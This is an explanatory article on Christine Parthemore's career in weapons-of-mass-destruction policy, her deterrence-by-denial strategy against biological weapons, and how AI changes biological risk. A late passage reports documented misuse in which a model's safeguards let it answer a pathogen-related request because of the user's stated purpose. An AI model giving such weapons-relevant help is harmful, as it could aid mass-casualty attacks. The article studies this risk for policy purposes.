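# Christine Parthemore on AI, biological weapons and nuclear risk

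## Who is Christine Parthemore, and what has she worked on?

Christine Parthemore is an American security analyst who works on weapons of mass destruction and the effects of climate change on security. She advised the Pentagon's office for nuclear, chemical and biological defense. In January 2020 she became chief executive of the Council on Strategic Risks (CSR), a nonprofit, nonpartisan policy institute in Washington. Mallory Stewart, a lawyer and former State Department official, has since succeeded her.

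Parthemore has spent much of her career on efforts to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which are nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. This work has ranged from destroying chemical arms to helping other countries strengthen their biosecurity. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its intended effect, as a ready supply of vaccines might do against a biological weapon. Deterrence by cost imposition means discouraging an attack by threatening to punish the attacker, for instance with nuclear retaliation.

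Parthemore has worked on both biological and nuclear weapons, inside government and out, which is the main reason to ask what she thinks about artificial intelligence. AI could change who is able to make a dangerous pathogen and how leaders make decisions in a nuclear crisis. Most people who write about one of these problems have little direct experience with the other. She has published far more about the weapons than about AI, though, and some of CSR's AI work was done by her colleagues.

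### Before CSR

Early in her career, Parthemore was an assistant to the journalist Bob Woodward. She contributed to two of his best-selling books, which World Politics Review identifies as *The Secret Man*, about his Watergate source, and *State of Denial*, his third book on George W. Bush's administration at war.

She then joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, where she became a fellow and directed the Natural Security Program. The program studied how energy, minerals, land, water, climate change and the loss of species affect foreign policy and defense. She wrote or co-wrote more than a dozen reports on these subjects, and co-wrote a chapter of *Climatic Cataclysm*, a 2008 book on climate change as a national security problem. She holds a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown, and her academic background included nonproliferation, the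 effort to stop WMD from spreading.

She next worked at the Defense Department as senior advisor to the assistant secretary in charge of nuclear, chemical and biological defense. The assistant secretary's office managed more than $3 billion a year, some of it for research and development and some for buying equipment and systems. It also handled compliance with arms treaties and ran partnership programs with other countries. According to *Christine Parthemore*, a biography from the Center for Climate and Security, one of CSR's institutes, the office also directed the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defense and energy officials coordinate work on the US nuclear arsenal.

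The $3 billion reflects the size of the office more than Parthemore's own authority. According to the Belfer Center's *Christine L. Parthemore*, a biography from before she led CSR, she "advised and assisted in managing" the money. She managed major projects herself in the Asia-Pacific and the Middle East. Her work also included biosecurity programs, which help partner countries build defenses against biological dangers, and joint planning with foreign governments for emergencies and disease outbreaks.

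Two of her assignments concerned chemical weapons. One was a multi-year effort that CSR, in its biographies of her, describes as "leading to" the international mission that removed and destroyed Syria's chemical arms. The Belfer Center describes the effort as "contributing to" the mission. The Belfer Center's wording is safer, since many governments and officials would have been involved in such a mission.

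The other was the destruction of America's own stockpile. According to Lawfare's *Christine Parthemore*, she "helped oversee" the program. She had left the Pentagon by 2016, years before workers at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket filled with sarin, a nerve agent, on July 7, 2023. That met a commitment to finish by the end of September. The U.S. Department of Defense quoted William LaPlante, one of its under secretaries, as saying that an international body had never before verified the destruction of an entire category of declared WMD. Helping to oversee a successful program, even for only some of its middle years, is a real credential on the practical side of disarmament, which involves plants, contracts and inspections as much as treaties.

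She spent 2016 in Tokyo as an International Affairs Fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy organization. She researched civilian nuclear power there, particularly Japan's approach to nuclear cooperation with other countries and trends in nuclear exports. She also founded a firm, CLP Global.

Biographies disagree about when Parthemore taught at Johns Hopkins University. The Global Governance Forum's *Christine Parthemore* lists her as an adjunct professor there from 2010 to 2012, while the Milken Institute's *Christine Parthemore* lists her as teaching there since 2010. The 2012 end date is almost certainly wrong, because the Belfer Center listed her as a current adjunct some time after her year in Tokyo. CSR's own notice of her appointment in 2020, the Center for Climate and Security's *Christine Parthemore Chosen as New CEO of the Council on Strategic Risks*,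 also gave her close to a decade of teaching and described her courses in the present tense. She designed and taught two courses, one on energy and environmental security and one on climate change and national security, and nearly all of her several hundred students were mid-career national security professionals. It is less certain whether she still teaches, because the Milken Institute's biography also lists her as CEO, a title she no longer holds, and so may be out of date.

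### CSR and the idea of converging risks

Parthemore was a founding member of CSR's board. When she took over as CEO, its co-founders and previous chief executives, Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell, became directors of research. Cause IQ's *Program areas at The Council on Strategic Risks* describes CSR's three institutes. The Center for Climate and Security studies climate change as a security threat. The Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons looks for ways to reduce nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. The Converging Risks Lab works on problems that span these fields.

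When she was appointed, Parthemore already directed the Nolan Center and managed the Climate-Nuclear-Security Project, and she kept a research role alongside the top job. She also helped launch the Alliance to End Biological Threats, according to the Milken Institute.

"Converging risks" is CSR's term for threats that make one another worse. The best practical example is the Climate-Nuclear-Security Project, which the Center for Climate and Security started in 2016 and Parthemore led from early on. She chaired its working group with Janne Nolan, a scholar of international affairs at George Washington University, for whom CSR's weapons center is named. The group met in Virginia for two days in May 2017. Its members included retired generals and admirals, nuclear policy specialists, journalists, the head of a nuclear fuel company, and Andy Weber, who later wrote about biological weapons with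 Parthemore.

The two chairs edited the group's first report. In *A Framework for Understanding and Managing the Intersection of Climate Change*, Parthemore and Nolan (2017) complained that discussions of climate and nuclear matters together rarely went beyond whether nuclear power is a good way to cut greenhouse gas emissions. They thought this left out security, and that a policy that deals with one danger while ignoring the others might be inefficient or even defeat its own purpose.

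One of their cases is Bangladesh, which faces rising seas and changes in the Himalayan glaciers, along with terrorism and a very dense population. It is also building nuclear reactors with Russian help. Reactors need competent guarding and regulation for decades, so anything that weakens the state during that time, including flooding, becomes a nuclear concern. In Jordan, climate change and the arrival of refugees have worsened a severe water shortage. The government wants nuclear energy partly to power desalination plants, but its nuclear plans have met opposition at home. India has nuclear weapons and is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it has cited climate change as a further reason to admit it to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of countries that sets rules for nuclear exports.

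Parthemore and Nolan sorted such links under five headings:

- security trends, including "nuclear latency", a country's capacity to build a bomb if it chose to
- social, political and economic disruption
- international rules and institutions, which steady things when they are strong
- science, technology, talent and markets
- particular regions of conflict, where all of the above come together

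They were most worried about South Asia, the Middle East, the South China Sea, and Central and North Africa. They argued that small events there could reinforce one another and change the whole system in ways nobody had planned for, with nuclear war as one possible outcome.

The cases show that several stresses can fall on one country at the same time. They are weaker evidence that one stress causes another, and in none of the three has a climate shock yet led to a nuclear accident or a lost weapon. Parthemore and Nolan largely acknowledged this, writing that some of the trends evolve in parallel while others influence one another directly. They also noted that the group's members, chosen partly because they disagreed about nuclear power and the likelihood of nuclear use, had not endorsed every statement. The members did agree on two broad points, that these factors combine to drive security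 problems and that nuclear war and catastrophic climate change are two of the century's greatest dangers. The framework is therefore useful mainly as a list of places to look, and gives no guidance on how much a government should spend on any of them.

When the report came out, Parthemore defended the approach on the grounds that nobody knows the future of the climate or of nuclear energy, and that the United States cannot fully decide either one. "We must map the risks and opportunities involved with all potential outcomes," she said in a statement printed in the Center for Climate and Security's *Climate and Nuclear Security Framework Issued by Leading Experts* (2017). In line with this reasoning, the group's first recommendation was that planners write realistic scenarios for the likely crisis regions and play them as games to see which policies calm a situation and which make it worse.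 The center's page for the program lists two later publications by the working group, a second report from May 2018 and a March 2019 paper on climate trends in countries capable of making nuclear weapons.

As CEO, she applied the same thinking to how government is organized. In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, CSR published proposals for the next administration that called for a single White House strategy on strategic security risks, so that departments would plan for them together. "The next President can make tangible progress against the world's gravest threats," Parthemore said in the accompanying release, a copy of which is in Longterm Wiki's *The Council on Strategic Risks Offers Recommendations for the Next U.S. Administration*. She went on to name biological, climate and nuclear threats, but not AI.

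### The Converging Risks Lab and its AI fellowship

In 2025, CSR's Converging Risks Lab set up the AGI and National Security Convergence Project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. The lab is also home to the Climate-Nuclear-Security Project, according to Cause IQ. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The two organizations worried that AI was advancing faster than officials could prepare for it. They wanted to help decision-makers understand AGI well enough to keep humans in control, and to gain its benefits while guarding against its dangers.

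The project's main activity was a fellowship, whose call for applications survives in MyCVCreator's *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*. It was for US citizens in mid-career, usually with ten years or more of experience in fields such as diplomacy, defense, law or technology. Applicants did not need to know much about AI beforehand. The program ran from November 2025 to July 2026 and had three parts:

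- a course of six 90-minute meetings, half of them online, with set readings, guest experts and debates
- two scenario exercises in Washington, one at the start and one in May, on plausible futures for AI and its use by armed forces
- a final day of two "matrix games", in which players argue for what their moves would lead to, about how a crisis might escalate once superintelligence and military AI are involved

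The method resembles that of the climate and nuclear report. Eight years earlier, Parthemore and Nolan had also brought together people from separate professions and recommended scenarios and games as the next step. The resemblance is good evidence of a house style at CSR, but not of what Parthemore thinks about AGI. The call lists the Lab and the Future of Life Institute as the partners in charge, without naming an individual director or mentioning her. She was CEO when CSR advertised the fellowship, so she was responsible for the institution that hosted it, but any conclusions the fellows or the Lab's staff reach are theirs.

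### The change of chief executive

CSR changed leaders soon after the fellowship began. Stewart came to CSR from a career in arms control. In January 2021 she joined the National Security Council as senior director for arms control and nonproliferation. From April 2022 until January 2025 she headed the State Department's arms control bureau as an assistant secretary. Sandia National Laboratories' *Mallory Stewart* lists her next role as executive vice president of CSR.

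The best clue to the date of the handover is a headline of December 8, 2025, "Mallory Stewart to Assume CEO Role for The Council on Strategic Risks", which Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites in its record on Parthemore. The headline announces the change but doesn't give the day Stewart started. Stewart did take over. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists her as CEO in its biography *Mallory Stewart*, as does the Foreign Policy Association in *America's Strategic Risks*, its listing for a talk on September 30, 2026.

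Parthemore's current position is unclear. Longterm Wiki lists her as "Former CEO & Director, Nolan Center", which could mean that she still directs the center or that she has left both jobs. Lawfare and the Milken Institute still list her as both CEO of CSR and director of the Nolan Center, so neither is a reliable source for her current position.

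## How do Parthemore and Weber propose to make biological weapons obsolete?

Parthemore's main proposal on biological weapons is that the United States should become so good at spotting and stopping outbreaks that an attacker would gain little by starting one. She developed it with Andy Weber, a senior fellow at CSR. Weber spent decades in government, including five and a half years as the assistant secretary of defense in charge of the office where Parthemore worked. They made the argument most directly in a 2021 article, which followed two workshops that CSR ran with Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons work.

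### The Sandia workshops

The first workshop took place on August 27, 2019, at Sandia's site in Livermore, California. The participant list has 33 names, about ten of them from Sandia. The others included Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, Patrick Boyle of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and officials from the defense and health departments. Robert Kadlec, then the health department's assistant secretary for preparedness and response, led the session on solutions. Parthemore moderated the last session, on how to move forward.

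Singh, Parthemore and Weber (2019) never define "obsolete" in *Making Bioweapons Obsolete*, their account of the day. They cite two successes as signs that the goal is possible: a stockpile of smallpox vaccine large enough for every American, and the Ebola vaccine that the US government helped to develop around the time of the 2014 outbreak in West Africa. Neither vaccine stops anyone from trying to build a weapon, so "obsolete" seems to describe a weapon that could still exist but would achieve little. A Sandia National Laboratories news release, *Can the US make bioweapons obsolete?*, went further and referred to "ultimately eliminating" biological threats. The participants couldn't agree on how far the goal should cover natural disease, or how to divide attention between familiar agents and newly engineered ones.

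Participants also disagreed about whether a good defense would deter attackers. Some thought a plausible defense might be enough. Others replied that attackers may not reason so carefully, or may use a biological weapon in desperation whether or not it works. Participants were also split over attribution, the ability to establish who carried out an attack. Some thought a fast, effective response could deter attacks even without attribution, while others considered it essential against states and their proxies. The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which bars anyone from reporting who said what, so Parthemore's position that day is unknown.

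The three organizers kept their recommendations separate from the participants' views, and most of them concerned the next workshop. The organizers wanted it to focus on deliberate attacks, because natural outbreaks tend to dominate any discussion and some defenses against outbreaks don't work against weapons. They also wanted a layered defense against states and state-like groups, more people from industry and universities, and a better plan for explaining the problem to officials and the public.

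Participants in the discussion recalled that the government had paid for facilities to make vaccines and other medical countermeasures, and that several of these facilities later closed or passed to foreign owners. They concluded that building a plant isn't enough if nobody pays to keep it running between emergencies.

COVID-19 overtook the plan. By the time CSR and Sandia released the report in 2020, the virus was spreading around the world, and their second workshop, held online that August, dealt with the response to it. Sandia National Laboratories and the Council on Strategic Risks' *Critical steps in preventing future pandemics* (2021) drew five recommendations from it:

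- keep up the cooperation between government, industry and universities that the pandemic had produced
- detect biological threats earlier
- make and distribute medical countermeasures faster
- build a domestic biotechnology industry able to respond quickly, and keep it healthy
- improve coordination and spare capacity, which might make a major reorganization of government unnecessary

This report gave more attention to speed than the 2019 report did, and it could draw on a real emergency. In the press release, carried by YubaNet (2021), Parthemore endorsed the last point, saying that the recommended steps, if successful, "may be more effective than major government reorganization". She may be right, but the experts behind this advice were leading parts of the response in existing agencies, companies and universities, so they had some reason to prefer the current structure.

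### From early warning to a futile attack

Parthemore and Weber (2021) turned these ideas into a strategy in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*. Each step of their argument depends on the one before.

Parthemore and Weber's proposal begins with detecting dangerous organisms early, ideally before many people fall ill. They suggest constant genetic sequencing, including tests of wastewater from ships, military bases and large cities, with AI helping increasingly. They write that much of a global system already exists, partly because the Pentagon had spent years helping other countries build laboratories and skills. They say this work helped identify the first COVID-19 case outside China.

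Sequencing also identifies the pathogen and allows scientists to track how it behaves. Laboratories can use the genetic sequence to design a diagnostic test, which commanders or health officials can use to find out who has been infected. Meanwhile, they can hand out drugs already known to help, issue protective equipment and keep personnel on base until they know more. Vaccines and new treatments come next, and the quickest way to produce them is with a "platform", a common production method that manufacturers can adapt to a new pathogen. Parthemore and Weber's main example is mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions that prompt the body to make a piece of the pathogen and so learn to recognize it.

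If all this works, an attack would cause far less harm than the attacker wanted. A government considering such a weapon would foresee this and decide against using it, or against developing it.

This goes beyond the aim of the Pentagon's Chemical Biological Defense Program, which is to let American forces fight and win where an enemy has used such weapons. The military could meet that standard even if an attack devastated civilians at home, and that result might satisfy the attacker. Parthemore and Weber want defenses good enough to dissuade an attacker beforehand. They see vaccination the same way. When General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told troops in 2021 that COVID-19 vaccination was about protecting the force and keeping it ready, Parthemore and Weber agreed but thought he could have added deterrence. In their account, the United States developed smallpox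 and anthrax vaccines partly to deter countries such as the Soviet Union from using those diseases as weapons.

The last step is the hardest to secure because it depends on the adversary's judgment. According to another article on War on the Rocks, the national security website that published theirs, the adversary decides whether deterrence succeeds, based on its own view of what it stands to gain and lose. Parthemore and Weber accept a version of this. They worry that hostile powers became more interested in biological weapons after watching Washington mishandle COVID-19, and they say that denial will be credible only if Americans and their leaders are united against biological threats, a demanding condition that laboratory work cannot meet.

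### What the COVID-19 timeline implies

Parthemore and Weber cite the pandemic as evidence that the tools now exist. South Korea developed one diagnostic test in two weeks, and one vaccine candidate was ready for clinical trials in just over a month. They write that discovery, testing and approval "then" took about 11 months, a process that had usually taken more than ten years. Because discovery comes before trials, the 11 months probably overlap with the month before trials began, so the whole process would have taken 11 or 12 months.

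To see what such delays mean for a contagious agent, suppose that 100 people are infected at the start, the total doubles every five days, and nobody does anything to slow the spread.

| Milestone | Time, from Parthemore and Weber | Infections by then in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic test | 2 weeks | about 700 |
| Vaccine candidate ready for trials | just over a month | about 13,000 |
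| Vaccine approved | 11 to 12 months | nearly everyone who could catch it, months earlier |

At that rate, the total would pass the population of the United States in less than four months. Real epidemics slow down well before then, as people become immune or avoid one another, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that a vaccine designed after the attack would arrive too late to prevent a fast-spreading disease from causing widespread harm, even at the record speed of 2020. For most of the first year, the response would depend on tests, isolation, protective equipment and drugs already in stock. The example also shows why early warning comes first in the argument. Starting the response ten days sooner would leave a quarter as many people infected at each of the first two milestones.

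Most of the delay came during trials and approval, after the vaccine candidate existed, so designing the next candidate in a week instead of a month would save only a few weeks. Parthemore and Weber say that work to speed up the process was already under way, but they don't say how fast it would have to be to make an attacker give up.

Parthemore and Weber blame America's poor results against COVID-19, with more than 650,000 deaths when they wrote, largely on political failure and imperfect use of good tools. Politics can explain part of that toll, but no leader could have offered the public an approved vaccine in the spring of 2020. South Korea supports their case better than the American vaccine program does, because South Korea's early success came from testing and other public health measures before any vaccine was available.

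Unlike a contagious agent, anthrax doesn't pass from person to person, so an attack can only harm the people it exposes. But it is very deadly, and Parthemore and Weber think a large attack could kill millions. A vaccine that arrives a year later would be too late for them. Governments can protect people by stockpiling antibiotics and protective equipment, practicing a plan for using them quickly, and vaccinating widely. They can prepare this way because they already know about anthrax. Against an unfamiliar contagious agent, they have less to stockpile and depend much more on detection and slowing the spread.

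### What they asked the government to do

Parthemore and Weber wanted the Biden administration to formally adopt deterrence by denial. They asked the Pentagon to write the idea into its biodefense posture review and the national defense strategy, which it was then updating. They wanted it to appear next in the instructions and budgets for individual programs, above all the Chemical Biological Defense Program. They also wanted the United States to stop using nuclear threats to deter biological attack.

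Parthemore and Weber thought this required no large new programs, only an end to recent cuts. In April 2021 the White House had told the Defense Department to prioritize working with other countries to reduce biological threats, watching for new diseases, and developing medical countermeasures. The department's first budget under Biden then cut the Biological Threat Reduction Program, its main partnership program in this field, by nearly 45%. Parthemore and Weber asked the Pentagon to restore such programs to their earlier funding levels in its next budget. The request follows from their argument, since these partnerships supply much of the early warning that the rest of the strategy depends on. But they didn't estimate what the full strategy would cost, and their claim that it needs no significant new programs is hard to reconcile with monitoring major cities continuously and keeping factories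 ready for an emergency.

They also called for more exercises with allies. Their model is Able Response, a series that the United States and South Korea ran between 2011 and 2015 to practice responding to a North Korean biological attack. One purpose was to show North Korea a response strong enough to make it doubt that attacking was worthwhile. New exercises would practice early detection and the quick development of tests and countermeasures.

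Parthemore and Weber present South Korea's good start against COVID-19 as a benefit of this cooperation. It may have helped, but the changes South Korea made to its public health system after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, probably helped more. It is even harder to know whether the exercises influenced North Korea, because the absence of an attack could mean that deterrence worked or that North Korea never planned one.

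### Is denial enough?

The closest challenge to their argument comes from Diane DiEuliis and James Giordano, who work on weapons of mass destruction at the National Defense University (NDU), a Pentagon institution that educates senior officers and officials. They agree that denial is a staple of American strategy, and Parthemore and Weber had written that it had been in the background for decades. Parthemore and Weber wanted to state the policy openly and fund it properly, but DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) argue in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* that denial is not enough by itself.

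Their main objection is that denial is reactive. Even very good detection may miss a new agent at first, and countermeasures take time to develop, make, distribute and administer. Soldiers and civilians suffer in the meantime, as the COVID-19 timeline suggests. DiEuliis and Giordano add that biotechnology is spreading to smaller states, groups and even skilled individuals, which leaves defenders with too many possible threats to cover. They want to disrupt weapons programs before an attack through export controls, sanctions, cyber operations and seizures of materials. Over time, they would also limit a rival's access to specialized equipment and expertise. They admit these measures could drive programs further into hiding or obstruct useful research.

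The 2021 article allows a partial reply. Parthemore and Weber's strategy would include keeping dangerous materials out of the wrong hands, so their version of denial starts before an attack. The program whose budget they most wanted to restore works to reduce threats abroad. They also don't rely on defense alone. In discussing anthrax, they write that the denial of catastrophic effects "and the risk of retaliation" should together discourage an attacker. They could also say that an imperfect defense can deter an attacker who expects too little from the attack to justify the risk.

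This answers much of the NDU criticism but does less to address small attacks. Parthemore and Weber want to make "mass-effect" attacks futile, but some attackers may not seek mass effects. The 2019 workshop report had already noted that a rival power might prefer a small, stealthy attack that stays below the threshold for a US response. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others, yet the clean-up cost billions of dollars, as Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) recount in *Deterrence by Resilience*. Good medical defenses would have done little to prevent that expense.

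Small attacks also matter in a war between major powers. *Biosecurity 2026*, a bibliography for a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), summarizes a 2025 article on China by Al Mauroni and Glen Cross. Mauroni and Cross found no public proof that China has an offensive program today, but thought Washington should plan for limited or novel biological attacks in a regional crisis. They also thought that China's nuclear arsenal makes American threats of retaliation less believable. This partly supports Parthemore and Weber's argument, because defense matters more when the threat of retaliation is weaker. But the defense would also have to work against limited attacks on military targets, where the attacker might need only a short disruption.

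Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, offer a broader alternative. They consider both denial and punishment insufficient, partly because the source of a biological attack may stay uncertain. They propose "deterrence by resilience", which means reducing the harm from an attack and recovering quickly, so that adversaries lose confidence that attacking will benefit them. They think this could deter attacks even when nobody can prove who was responsible.

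Most of this is denial as Parthemore and Weber define it. Both proposals depend on early detection and fast countermeasures, and both aim to persuade attackers that the weapon will achieve less than they hope. The Harvard team adds recovery, including matters such as drug supply chains, and much practical detail. They propose a trust fund to pay for biological early warning over many years, which would help with the unstable funding that was a concern at the 2019 workshop. They also propose keeping clinical trial systems ready at major hospitals and funding prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses. These two proposals address the long wait for trials and approval, the stage for which Parthemore and Weber offered least. The practical proposals matter more than the new name, and they would also strengthen a denial strategy.

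### What US policy has adopted since

The Biden administration's next major document was the White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022), which dealt with natural, accidental and deliberate threats together. The Pentagon's biodefense review followed in 2023 and created a Biodefense Council, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Newly Released Biodefense Posture Review*. Neither seems to have settled the question of deterrence. Almost five years after Parthemore and Weber asked for a holistic strategy for deterring biological weapons, the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026) concluded that the United States still did not have one. The NDU study drew on two expert meetings in 2025.

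The Pentagon has since moved closer to their language. Robert Kadlec, who led the session on solutions at the 2019 workshop, now holds a Pentagon post much like Weber's old one. At the launch of the NDU study in March 2026, he presented a campaign to deter biological attack. According to Tune (2026), in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, officials discussed a "denial defense" and a world that regards biological weapons as "strategically futile". The campaign includes better disease monitoring, medical countermeasures and work with other countries to reduce threats. But it gives punishment a larger place than Parthemore and Weber did. One part is devoted to identifying attackers and holding them accountable, and Kadlec said that anyone who used such weapons would "regret their choice". Tune doesn't credit Parthemore, Weber or CSR. Kadlec's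 role in the 2019 workshop shows that he knew of the idea, but it had been in circulation for decades and he may have got it elsewhere.

The Center for Global Security Research's *Biosecurity 2026* (2026), a summary of the March workshop at Livermore, reports that many experts think America is more vulnerable to biological threats than ever. The government has also moved away from what Parthemore and Weber recommended in one important area. Graham and colleagues record that the health department ended 22 investments in mRNA vaccine development in August 2025. The department said these vaccines fail to protect against upper respiratory infections and that it would favor other types, such as whole-virus vaccines. This objection doesn't address the main reason Parthemore and Weber valued mRNA, which was its speed against a new pathogen. With less federal money for the technology, the United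 States will probably find it harder to get another vaccine ready for trials in just over a month.

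## What does AI change in her case on biological threats?

Parthemore's only clear published statement about AI and biology treats AI as a tool for defenders. In September 2021, she and Weber wrote that genetic sequencing, "enhanced by machine learning and AI", was making early warning realistic. The claim was reasonable, because sequencing machines produce huge numbers of short fragments of genetic code, and software has to work out which organisms they came from. The article doesn't discuss how AI might help an attacker, probably because it came out more than a year before ChatGPT.

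She doesn't appear to have published anything about AI and biological weapons since then. An undated HSToday article quotes her on a report about pathogen early warning that she wrote with Bill Beaver, a CSR fellow. She listed "rapidly-advancing technologies" among the reasons for optimism, along with good laboratories and trained staff, but didn't mention AI. Beaver pointed to metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one organism.

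She has probably thought about the subject more than this suggests. Catalyze's *Frontiers in Biosecurity*, the listing for an online discussion of AI and biological risk, includes her on a panel with Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The listing is undated but calls her the former CEO of CSR, so the event dates from around or after the handover to Stewart. It describes her as having led CSR's work where biosecurity and AI meet. There seems to be no public record of what she said. The listing also uses the present tense for her role running the Nolan Center, which is some evidence that she kept that job.

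Weber has been more explicit about the dangers. In an online question-and-answer session, someone asked him how likely it was that AI would have been involved if people caused a biological catastrophe within the next 15 years that killed more than 1% of humanity. Weber replied that he would not be at all surprised if it was. He worries that AI will spread know-how to more people, as the internet did. For thirty years some terrorist groups have wanted biological weapons, but the authorities stopped them or they weren't very capable, and AI could make such groups more capable. He also worries that skilled actors will use AI to engineer enhanced pathogens. He was glad that responsible AI companies were working hard on guardrails against both dangers. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, his answer isn't a forecast that one will happen. Parthemore wrote an article with him in 2021, but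 that doesn't commit her to his answer.

### How much does AI help an attacker?

Weber's worries are close to what a larger group of experts concluded in June 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes their meeting, which brought together more than 50 people from universities, companies and government. The federation held it with the Future of Life Institute, which was also CSR's partner in its AI fellowship. Several participants thought that general chatbots make it easier for people with little training to cause biological harm. Others were more concerned about biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to help with tasks such as designing proteins, and which may extend what experts can do.

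This was expert opinion, and the participants complained that measurement was lagging. One pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

Better measurements have come out since. Most concern "uplift", the difference between what a person can do with AI and what the same person could do with other resources, such as an internet search. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues review the main studies in their Harvard report.

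| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Attack plans that teams wrote with and without a chatbot | No statistically significant difference in the plans' viability |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025 | Laboratory skills, with a sample of ten | "Consistent with" some uplift |
| Controlled study of novices, 2026 | Biology questions on a computer, with a chatbot or with only the internet | The chatbot group was 4.16 times more accurate |
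| Anthropic, June 2026 | Plans for beneficial experiments by pairs of generalist biologists using its models | Expert graders rated the plans as good as specialists' plans, or better |

RAND's result is out of date because the researchers used models from late 2023. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. The novice study has the best design of the four for Weber's first worry, because it compares beginners with a proper control group, but answering virology questions is very different from growing a virus. Anthropic's exercise also stopped at planning. Still, one pair finished in about 16 hours what the graders thought could have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The models invented citations and sometimes lost track of earlier constraints, though Anthropic thought better prompting and software could fix several such faults.

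In June 2026 Anthropic judged from its own tests that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and then use, weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It thought the models fell short of a higher threshold, for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than it had been for earlier models. The finding is more credible because AI developers have commercial reasons to play such results down, although they also have some reason to advertise their models' capabilities.

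AI seems to help experts as well as beginners. In January 2026, podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded an interview with Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They discussed Anthropic research in which biologists with doctorates became meaningfully better at weapons-relevant tasks with AI. The effect grew with each generation of models.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that AI has substantially lowered the barriers to information, but that practical laboratory skill remains a real obstacle. That seems right, and it means Weber's first worry is well supported on knowledge and planning but much less so on laboratory work.

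The evidence on enhanced pathogens is thinner. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found a distinct lack of data on the risks of biological design tools, because most studies had looked at chatbots. It also concluded that designing an agent that spreads from person to person is more complicated than designing a toxic molecule. Scientists have since used AI to produce novel viruses, and Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that this work is a reason to build layered defenses now, before anyone shows that AI-enabled weapons work. According to the interview with Moulange, the AI-designed viruses announced in September 2025 were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people, and many of them were viable. This shows that AI can help design a working virus, but the bacteriophage work didn't attempt the much harder problem of designing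 one that spreads among humans and does what an attacker wants.

Governments can hire experts, so access to information was never their main obstacle. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think the important question is whether AI could make a biological weapon easier to control and aim, and less likely to spread back to the country that used it. Fear of this blowback is one reason capable states have mostly held back, so a more controllable weapon would weaken a restraint that doesn't depend on anyone's defenses.

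Weber's comfort in company guardrails applies mainly to chatbots. Safeguards are weakest on the tools most relevant to Weber's second worry, biological design tools and related models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, citing a January 2025 count, report that developers have put safeguards on an estimated 3% of them. Many of these tools come from academic laboratories, which normally publish the full model, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. When Google DeepMind tried to restrict AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, scientists protested in an open letter, and within six months the company released the code and the model.

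### The case that policy is chasing hypotheticals

Some people who work on these weapons think AI gets too much attention. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that discussion of unconventional weapons has become "so fantastical as to be unserious". They write that imagined AI bioweapons fill the headlines while Russia uses chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine and the Chinese military rethinks biological warfare. Mauroni's complaint is about priorities, and he still takes biological weapons seriously. In 2025 he urged Washington to plan for limited Chinese biological attacks.

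Arnold and Mauroni base much of their argument on history. In their account, technical advisers who knew the weapons guided the debate during the Cold War. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, people from neighboring or unrelated fields took over with untested scenarios about terrorists, and policymakers lost interest after American forces found no such weapons in Iraq. Arnold and Mauroni expect the same cycle with AI. Meanwhile, the government has lost reporting, advice and meetings that might correct it. Congress ended an annual report on countering proliferation in 2013, the Pentagon closed an advisory committee on threat reduction in 2019, and a yearly conference for policy and technical staff lapsed after 2023. Arnold and Mauroni want decisions to draw more often on data about current weapons trends, and they want clearer arrangements for working with companies and researchers.

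Kathleen Vogel takes a milder version of the same view. Writing for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish research center, she calls AI-enabled bioweapons a possible but distant concern.

One change is that there are now documented cases of AI misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic documented, for the first time, incidents of misuse that could support the development of a biological weapon, and Google reported one user who tried to create a guide to developing one. None of the incidents was an attack. Nathan Paxton describes both companies' reports in *Trump-Xi Summit*, an article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. In one of Anthropic's cases, the safeguards let the model answer because the user's stated purpose was to weaken a pathogen, which is also how scientists make some vaccines. Paxton is cautious about what such cases prove, since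 the same methods are used for medicine and weapons and reveal little about a user's intent.

The sceptics also separate AI too sharply from the trends they want officials to watch. China is one of their main examples, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe substantial Chinese investment in AI for biology. Anyone assessing what the Chinese military could do with biology in ten years would have to take AI into account, although this investment is not evidence of a weapons program.

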